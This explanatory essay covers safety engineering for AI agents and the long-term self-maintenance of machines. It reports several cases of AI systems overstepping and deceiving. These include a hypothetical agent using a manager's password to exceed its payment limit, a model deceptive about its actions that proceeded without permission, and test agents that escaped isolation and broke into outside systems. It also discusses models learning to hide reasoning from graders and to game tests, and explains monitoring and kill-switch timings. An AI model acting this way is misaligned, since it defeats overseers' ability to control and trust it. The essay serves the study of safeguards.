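A safety case is one of many methods that AI developers can borrow from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Pan and colleagues propose borrowing a whole programme, in which engineers define what counts as a failure, where the system will operate and what evidence would show that it is reliable. The engineers list the ways it could fail, test for them and monitor the system in use. They also record every incident, correct its cause and check whether the correction worked. Pan and colleagues think engineers can start with existing statistical methods but will need to redefine some of the terms.

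### A failure-mode table

For decades, engineers have used *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which they list the ways a system could fail, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. For AI, Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop of planning and acting, the agent's conduct (whether it stays within its authority), and the network of agents and people around it.

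The table applies this to an imaginary agent that pays a company's invoices. The numbers are invented.

| Failure | Warning sign | Control | Failures a year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component: the agent retrieves an old price list | Price differs from the last invoice | Check the date of the source | 100 | $50 |
| Loop: it pays twice because the payment system was slow to reply | Two payments for one invoice | Confirm the first payment's status before retrying | 20 | $1,000 |
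| Conduct: it uses a manager's saved password to exceed its limit | Login from an unexpected account | Separate program checks every payment | 0.1 | $500,000 |
| Network: another agent's summary omits a warning that new bank details are unconfirmed | Summary cites no source | Pass on the original email | 0.5 | $200,000 |

Pan and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the chance of a failure by its average severity. The old price list causes most of the failures but costs only $5,000 a year, while the misleading summary costs $100,000. They expect this pattern to be common with agents, because most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous. The most important numbers are also the hardest to estimate, because the company has about a 55% chance of seeing neither of the two most expensive failures in its first year.

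The table also considers one failure at a time, so it could easily miss a combination like the one at Three Mile Island.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. Instructions can guide the agent, but a separate program that the agent can't change has to enforce the access limits.

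### Counting failures and judging repairs

A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, the amount of use in which they occurred. Pan and colleagues show this with disengagements, events in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, using California's test records from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
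| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove more than 25 times as far as Zoox. Its apparent improvement could be due to chance. The monthly numbers varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from zero. Cruise and Pony AI did improve. These rates also exclude dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

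For an AI agent, exposure could be measured in hours of work or tool uses, but companies rarely publish either. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number alone doesn't show whether the company's agents are becoming safer. If incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, the rate would have fallen to a fifth of what it was. When incident reports lack exposure data, Pan and colleagues therefore use them only to classify causes. A single report can still show that a safeguard is able to fail.

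Repairs are also harder to judge. Replacing a car's fuel pump leaves the brakes unchanged, but retraining a model to fix one fault can change weights that it uses for many other tasks. Suppose retraining reduces the invoice agent's double payments from 20 a year to five but increases its wrong prices from 100 to 130. The agent now fails more often but costs the company $13,500 a year less. The company can see this only if it records every kind of failure, with its severity, before and after the repair.

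If a system improves itself, a higher test score may only mean that it has learned to exploit the test. Pan and colleagues want people to confirm any important change the system makes. They also acknowledge that no public collection of agent failures records how much the agents were used, which is needed to calculate failure rates. As a result, nobody has measured how much these controls reduce failures in real use.

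### A specification nobody can write

Pan and colleagues' programme depends on a definition of failure. Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can write one for the most ambitious kinds of AI.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes the methods of an engineering company where Byrnes used to work. Its staff built missile guidance systems and a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and they tested it to find where those predictions were wrong.

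Suppose engineers predict that a bracket will vibrate most strongly at 200 cycles per second, but in a test it does so at 170. The bracket may survive the test, but the engineers have misunderstood something that could matter more in space. The Parker Solar Probe team couldn't test its component in the Sun's atmosphere, yet the component worked there the first time.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how Amazon should run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. The AI would be valuable because it would work out what to do in situations nobody had foreseen, which is also why it would be impossible to specify its behavior in advance.

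Byrnes still thinks developers need safety-critical engineering. If AI systems get a chance to take power irreversibly, they will have to behave well the first time, and the Parker team's methods are the only ones Byrnes knows that give a new system a reasonable chance of doing so. Perhaps the specification should describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. Byrnes also thinks AI companies lack the skills, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to do this kind of engineering.

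Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued in 2021 that the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. Achiam called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later, he called for hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for different uses of AI.

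Developers have since done some of what Achiam wanted. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which its *Safety Systems* page describes as an account of how its models should behave. But a model may not follow its specification. In autumn 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The standards were still useful, because testers can't tell that a model has exceeded its authority unless somebody has defined it.

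Achiam's approach suits the invoice agent because a company can describe that agent's job fairly completely. Byrnes's objection applies to open-ended jobs, which Byrnes expects to be done by a kind of AI other than language models. If that is right, success with today's models is weak evidence about that other kind of AI.

### Working without a full specification

Some readers of Byrnes's essay suggested less ambitious goals, such as making narrow components extremely reliable. For instance, a single response from a language model might be made to resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. An agent that needed 10,000 such responses would have a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure, and an attacker would look for inputs that cause a failure. Byrnes also objected that a component's record in testing may not hold in new conditions. The suggestion works better for the ordinary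 software around the model, where a rule such as "Refuse every payment above $10,000" is as precise as a sensor's specification.

A limit on payments also follows another suggestion, which is to specify forbidden outcomes instead of correct actions, as Leveson's method does. Byrnes replied that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of rules, and that if we instead rely on the AI to follow the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" would work just as well as a long list. The invoice agent could get around its limit by splitting a $50,000 payment into six. A daily limit would close that loophole, but no simple check can enforce a rule against misleading suppliers.

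Even a clear prohibition can fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. OpenAI wanted to keep models in training off the internet, but on 20 September 2026 one of them got limited access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

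A third reader proposed having many AI systems check one another. If 99.9% of them behaved well, or all of them behaved well 99.9% of the time, people could treat the problem as one of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. If one system in 1,000 is bad, a majority of three chosen at random will be bad only about three times in a million. But if every system behaves badly in the same 0.1% of situations, a vote won't help. Copies of one model are probably closer to this second case, since even different models often share errors.

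Byrnes also considers the objection that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from small failures. In reply, Byrnes imagines people who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so they test one at a tenth of full power, then at two tenths. Each successful test shows only that a bomb of that power is safe. Gradual progress helps if smaller failures come first and people act on them, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026. It does not protect against a failure that becomes possible only when the system is powerful enough to make that failure irreversible.

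### Systems that adapt

The Parker team could predict a device's behavior from its parts. In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that neural networks are *complex adaptive systems*, whose many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Such systems often respond to control in unexpected ways. A road built to relieve congestion may attract enough new drivers to make the congestion worse. Similarly, a model trained by reviewers who make many mistakes may learn to deceive them, and then get better at deceiving them as they improve. Steinhardt therefore recommended starting with the best possible oversight.

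If Steinhardt is right, some standard engineering methods will work poorly inside a neural network. Engineers usually divide a machine into modules so that a fault stays in one place, but the parts of a network adapt to one another during training. Redundancy can even be a disadvantage. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher who disables one may see no change. Engineers would also find it hard to trace a failure to a single part, or to retest only the part that changed.

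One reader objected that Steinhardt's argument is partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to control. The reader also noted that Steinhardt's examples mostly involve a single attempt at control, whereas people can learn from repeated attempts. Unlike city planners, AI engineers can also test exactly the same system thousands of times, because a model's weights stay fixed after training unless it keeps learning in use.

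Methods such as limiting a network's access, monitoring what it does and being able to stop it should carry over best, because they don't depend on understanding the network. But training can undermine monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders used in training. If the graders had access to it, the model might learn to write reasoning that earns high scores and hides what it is doing.

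### What AI developers do now

OpenAI tightened its engineering after a serious incident in July 2026, when it was testing its agents' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Pan and colleagues find all four levels of failure in incidents of this kind: an agent finds a way out, continues past its boundary, and affects systems it has no authority to touch, while the people running the test fail to oversee it properly.

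OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before the model moves to each next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolation.

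OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Its September guidelines had called for several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. But the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration. It says the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

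*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI uses to stop a model quickly. Each research job receives an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing any output. If someone cancels the permission, output stops within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, all output stops. This is a sensible default for research, where halting a job creates little danger.

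CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the job if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On those figures, a model could keep working for an hour before the order came. Faster detection and decisions would therefore save much more time than eliminating the 35 seconds. Monitoring already adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

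OpenAI has also tested some of its corrections by recreating a few situations in which a model had misbehaved and running them again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Pan and colleagues recommend checking repairs this way, but the check covers only known kinds of misbehaviour, much like testing KataGo's defences against only the original adversary.

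In August, Anthropic argued that the safeguards described in its 186-page risk report made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

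### Who investigates, and who can stop the work

When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration, it can legally demand evidence, and it publishes its conclusions. AI has no equivalent yet, though in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company.

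Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

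OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no existing standards and that it expects to deepen them. The access is still valuable because assessors can examine unreleased models and training data that outsiders never see. However, assessors have access only on terms the company has agreed to, whereas an accident investigator doesn't need Boeing's agreement.

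Incident reporting is also less developed in AI. By the time of Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants were sending their regulator thousands of reports a year, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme that NASA runs separately from the FAA. OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six initial reports. It has also proposed shared rules for classifying and reporting incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Such rules will help most if one company's report leads others to check for the same weakness. The memos about Davis-Besse never led to such checks.

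OpenAI now has people with the power to stop its work. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that a committee of its board can delay releases, but that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever done so. The training halts of 2026 are better evidence that the company will stop when it has something to lose by stopping. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, since Altman said the model would not have been good for users anyway.

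In aviation and nuclear power, regulators can also stop the work, because a reactor needs a licence to operate and an airliner needs a certificate to carry passengers. OpenAI's September proposal for international standards explicitly excluded licensing, compulsory testing before release and official approval of models. On 30 November, the company proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company did not specify who would enforce this.

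OpenAI said its September halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, every American airline that flew the aircraft had to stop at once, so none lost passengers to a rival still flying it.

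## Could an artificial system last for centuries without people to repair it?

Aviation and nuclear power depend on people who inspect machines, replace worn parts and can order a shutdown. Nobody can replace worn parts on a deep space probe. NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, are the best-documented machines to have worked for decades without replacement parts.

### Voyager at 49

Engineers built the Voyagers to work for five years and explore Jupiter and Saturn, according to Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*. The spacecraft have now run for 49 years. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. NASA had received no scientific or engineering data from it since 14 November, though it was still sending its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the data.

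Voyager 1's carrier signal shows that its transmitter works and that one onboard computer is still pointing the antenna at Earth (IBTimes UK, *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*). NASA suspects a fault in a different computer, the flight data subsystem, which collects and formats the data. The agency was still diagnosing the problem on 27 November (Tangermann 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). Nobody knows yet whether the probe's scientific work has ended or only been interrupted.

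Spare equipment partly explains Voyager 1's long life. In 2024 the spacecraft turned off its main radio transmitter to save power, and a backup idle for more than four decades took over, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Engineers Revive Long-Dormant Thrusters on Voyager 1*. But EEJournal reports that the memory of the backup flight data computer failed on 6 October 1981, four years after launch, and all of Voyager 1's data have depended on a single computer since.

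Engineers have also preserved spare systems. *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission, describes how they switched Voyager 1 to a backup system before the original failed, keeping the original as a spare. During a temporary switch, the backup unexpectedly locked onto the Sun, so for the final switch nine days later they had the spacecraft use gyroscopes to stay steady. If they had waited for the original to fail, they would have discovered this problem during an emergency.

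Spare parts can't make up for the Voyager probes' falling power supply. Each probe gets its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts a year. Of the ten instruments each carried at launch, two are still on aboard Voyager 1 and three aboard Voyager 2, according to Jagran Josh's *Voyager 1 Stops Sending Science Data* (2026). JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that in September, to save power, engineers turned off three devices that help keep Voyager 1 warm and turned on three that use less power. They had to swap all three at once to keep heat reaching the right parts of the spacecraft. Without the swap, they would have had to turn off another instrument as early as summer 2027.

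By Laplace's rule, a machine that has worked for 49 years would have an even chance of working for another 49. That estimate is useless for a machine that runs on plutonium, much as it was for the Boeing 787 with its overflowing counter. Plutonium-238 loses half its heat every 88 years, so about 9% would be left after three centuries, even if every other part still worked.

### A repair at 24 billion kilometres

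On 14 November 2023 Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it could still receive commands. Universe Today reports that engineers went back to old documents and manuals for the onboard computers and sent a "poke" command that made the flight data computer transmit the contents of its memory. An engineer at NASA's antenna network decoded the transmission, which showed that a failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory.

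Nobody could replace the chip, so the team had to move the code it had held. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how engineers divided the code into sections and stored them in different places, because no single place in the remaining memory was large enough for all of it. They adjusted the sections so that they still worked together, and updated references elsewhere in the memory to the code's old location. They moved the code for engineering data first, on 18 April 2024. Signals took 22½ hours each way, so the team learned on 20 April that the change had worked. Normal science operations resumed by June.

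The spacecraft had some spare memory and a working radio, but people diagnosed the problem, designed the new layout and sent the code. They also revived a set of thrusters that everyone had considered dead, after one engineer thought of another possible cause for the failure.

Voyager 1 can deal with some faults on its own. In October 2026 one group of thrusters went offline, the probe switched to their backups, and contact returned after 48 hours, before engineers had sent any commands. But this automatic response, called *fault protection*, relies on people on Earth to take over. According to JPL, it puts the spacecraft in a stable state and pauses normal operations so that engineers have time to work out what is wrong.

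Voyager is good evidence that a well-made machine can last half a century with expert help by radio, but weak evidence about machines without that help. It is also one of the great successes of spaceflight, so we can't infer from it how long a typical probe would last.

Distance eventually makes help by radio impractical. If a repair takes 20 exchanges of command and reply, it would take at least 40 days for a probe one light-day away and about 170 years for a probe near the closest star beyond the Sun.

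### What self-maintenance requires

To manage without people, a machine would have to detect and diagnose its own faults, make or obtain new parts, keep itself supplied with energy and preserve its own instructions. Voyager does a little fault detection and diagnosis but cannot make or obtain new parts. Its energy is running out, and it could recover its lost code only because people on Earth could resend it.

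The machine would also have to be extremely good at repairs. Suppose it develops one fault a year that will destroy it unless it repairs the fault correctly. To have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, it must get no more than about one repair in 2,850 wrong.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another like itself. His answer had four parts: a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that operates the other two, and a description of all three devices. The constructor builds a second set of devices from the description. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller gives the duplicate to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

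Without the copier, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, states the principle that the machinery interprets the inherited information as instructions for building, and separately copies it without interpreting it. Living cells use their genes in the same two ways.

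Keeping the instructions separate would help with repairs too. Suppose a machine replaces each worn gear by measuring the old one, and every copy comes out 0.01 millimetres smaller than the last. The hundredth gear will be a millimetre too small. If the machine works from a stored drawing instead, no gear will be more than 0.01 millimetres off, as long as the drawing and the measuring tools stay accurate.

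Von Neumann worked out the details only for patterns on a mathematical grid, which need no raw material and do not rust. Taylor points out that even there the patterns do not maintain or repair themselves, and that neighbouring patterns can disrupt them. Later programs that reproduce inside a computer, such as Tierra and Avida, are more robust because the system stops them from overwriting one another. That protection comes from the designers rather than the programs, and people maintain the computer the programs run on.

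### The last few percent

In 1980 a NASA study group tried to apply the idea to real materials. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, describes a factory that would grow on the Moon from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would mine the soil, extract useful materials, make parts and assemble more of the factory, using sunlight for power. The group thought the seed could produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year, but NASA never built the factory.

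The group judged such a design by its *closure*, the extent to which a system can provide everything it needs to build itself. It assessed closure separately for matter, energy and information. Engineers can measure closure for matter as the share of a system's mass that the system can make from local raw materials.

At 96% closure, each new 100-ton factory would still need four tons of parts from Earth. If the number of factories doubled every year, one would become 1,024 in ten years, and the new ones would have needed about 4,100 tons of imports. A factory that only maintained itself would need much less, but it would still stop when it ran out of the parts it could not make.

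The last few percent are the hardest because every additional part needs tools, and the tools have parts of their own. A factory that can melt and cast metal can make beams, pipes and most of its own furnace. To make chips, it would also need extremely pure silicon, dozens of special chemicals, and machines that print patterns far smaller than a bacterium. Those machines contain chips too. Adding a chip plant could lower the factory's closure at first, because the plant would have thousands of parts that the factory couldn't make. Engineers call the remaining imports *vitamins*, since the system needs only small amounts but cannot do without them.

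The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for many years. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that such factories had never existed outside fiction, which is too strong if taken literally. But people supply Fanuc's factory with chips and other components. A factory that makes all its own parts from raw materials remains as hypothetical as it was in 1980.

A machine that can't make chips could carry spares. Suppose it uses 1,000 chips and 2% fail each year, so it needs 20 replacements a year. The table shows how many spares it would have to carry, depending on whether they also fail in storage.

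| Planned life | Spares needed if they never age | Spares needed if 0.5% fail in storage each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 300 years | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 years | 20,000 | 600,000 |

A store of spare parts could keep a system running for a century or two, but it would be impractical for a millennium, because nearly all the chips meant for the final centuries would fail in storage.

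Designers could make the problem easier by using simpler electronics. Voyager's flight data computer has only 16 kilobytes of memory, and a factory might be able to make a similar computer long before it could make a modern processor. But a machine able to diagnose unfamiliar faults would probably need advanced AI, and today's AI runs on the chips that are hardest to make.

### The case that it can be done

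Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people. They assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this would be technically possible, whether or not anyone should want it.

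The argument starts with digital storage. Parchment fades a little every year, but a bit is either 0 or 1, so a machine can compare several copies and restore any that differ from the majority. Suppose an archive holds a trillion bits, and each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. The table shows the average number of wrong bits after 1,000 years.

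| Copies | If a machine compares and corrects them every year | If nobody compares them until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 10^(−13) | 0.1 |

With yearly correction, keeping five copies instead of three makes errors 300,000 times rarer and takes only two thirds more storage. This part of the argument is hard to dispute and is consistent with Sandberg and Armstrong's finding that the number of backups need only grow with the logarithm of time. Storing the copies far apart would also protect them against fires, earthquakes and most other local disasters.

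The difference between the columns comes from maintenance, for which Finnveden and colleagues rely on AI workers to run the comparisons, replace the storage and make new hardware. If AI could do everything that people do, closure would no longer be an obstacle, because the workers could run mines, power stations and chip plants, and human industry as a whole already makes all its own parts. The system that lasted would then be something like an industrial civilisation, and the argument gives little reason to think that a single sealed machine could last as long.

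### What exact copies cannot fix

Correcting errors in a stored file doesn't fix bugs in the program it contains. If the program has a counter that will overflow in its 200th year, all nine copies will have the same counter. The copies may also depend on the same supplier of storage chips or the same power grid. In Eubanks's model of survival by copying, even a small constant chance of losing every copy at once made eventual loss certain.

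Exact preservation can also conflict with repair. Suppose Voyager 1 had carried a program that compared its memory with the original layout and reversed any change. The program would have protected the spacecraft against stray radiation for decades. But when engineers moved code off a failed chip in 2024, it would have moved the code back.

*AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer, which is that only the goals have to stay fixed. The AI can change its hardware and methods as conditions require, which is much more flexible than freezing the whole system. The institution can also store complete AI systems from its early days and restart them to ask whether a new plan fits the original goals. However, in von Neumann's terms, copying the instructions perfectly doesn't ensure that the machinery will interpret them well. A restarted AI would have to judge conditions that nobody had imagined when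 its developers trained it, and a judgement that was sensible in the first century might not be sensible in the fiftieth.

Another possibility is to let copies vary so that selection keeps the ones that suit new conditions, as in nature. So far this has worked poorly in artificial systems. Taylor found that most evolving programs soon reach a state beyond which nothing really new appears, and six years later Gershenson and Čejková still considered continued evolution perhaps the greatest challenge for such software. Even if it succeeded, selection favours whatever persists, so a distant descendant of a weather satellite might survive well without reporting the weather. The original system would then have ended, if the test is whether it still performed its stated function.

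Unforeseen environments are the hardest objection to address by calculation. A designer can estimate how fast plutonium decays or how often chips fail, but has no failure rate for conditions that nobody has thought of. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that capable AI could study new threats and respond, as people do. They may be right, but their argument then depends more on how well AI can maintain things over long periods than on digital storage.

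### How well do AI agents look after themselves?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It also found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

The half-hour figure, from February 2026, is already out of date. By November, METR's longest time horizon was 27 hours at the usual 50% success rate, and probably at least four hours at 80%. Agents have probably improved most at tasks like rearranging Voyager's code, because a program can check whether every reference points to the right place. But a machine that must last for centuries also needs an agent that keeps doing easy tasks without ever forgetting an important one.

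*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested something closer to this in a computer game. Fourteen AI models each controlled a character in a shared world for seven hours. The characters needed food and rest, and could gather materials, make tools, build shelters and explore dungeons. The models all used the same general-purpose coding software and had the game's documentation, but no ready-made strategies or web access. A model could give its character one command at a time, or write a program that kept running between the model's decisions.

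Eleven of the 14 agents kept their characters' food and energy from running out at least 85% of the time, and every character that starved eventually found something to eat. Ten agents learned to sow, harvest and cook, though none cooked more than one kind of meal.

The agents recovered well, though not always quickly, when the game reported an error. One model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, tried 468 invalid building sites along with seven valid ones. The agents' recovery was better than readers of the *International AI Safety Report* might have expected, but the game reported every rejected command, and many real faults produce no message.

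The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five agents completed a shelter of 37 pieces, a job of several hundred steps. The guide's page on housing also explained how to fit a lock, which required two units of wood and one of stone. Three of the five fitted one. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other activities as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents' attention on the main job, while a step without a counter was easy to overlook. Much preventive maintenance has no counter either. An unlubricated bearing gives no error message until it is too late, so a long-lived system would need a counter or a similar prompt for every job that matters.

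Writing programs seems to have helped. Stronger agents spent their early hours testing the rules and correcting their scripts, and then advanced in bursts. Gemini 4 Argon built and locked its shelter and used only 1,935 actions in the whole run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used more than 13,000 and placed one piece. A machine could sensibly divide its work in a similar way, with simple programs doing routine upkeep and an AI model writing them and handling exceptions. But Lin and colleagues did not test agents without programs, so the stronger models may have just been better at everything.

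The agents hardly cooperated. In seven hours they completed one trade with each other, two units of cloth for one of wood. Two pairs formed parties to explore a dungeon, but neither pair went in together. The lack of free-text chat made cooperation harder, but an automated economy that maintained its own chip plants would need cooperation on an enormous scale.

A game is limited evidence about physical survival. Its rules are fixed and documented, its materials are simple, and a character knocked down in a dungeon can go back in. The models ran on computers that people powered and maintained, and a century is about 125,000 times as long as the test. Lin and colleagues ran the main comparison only once, and they note that an agent that spent time on a shelter had less time for dungeons, so another run could easily rank the models differently. A more informative experiment would put agents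 in charge of a real workshop with worn equipment and a limited stock of parts, and record how long the workshop kept running before a person had to step in.
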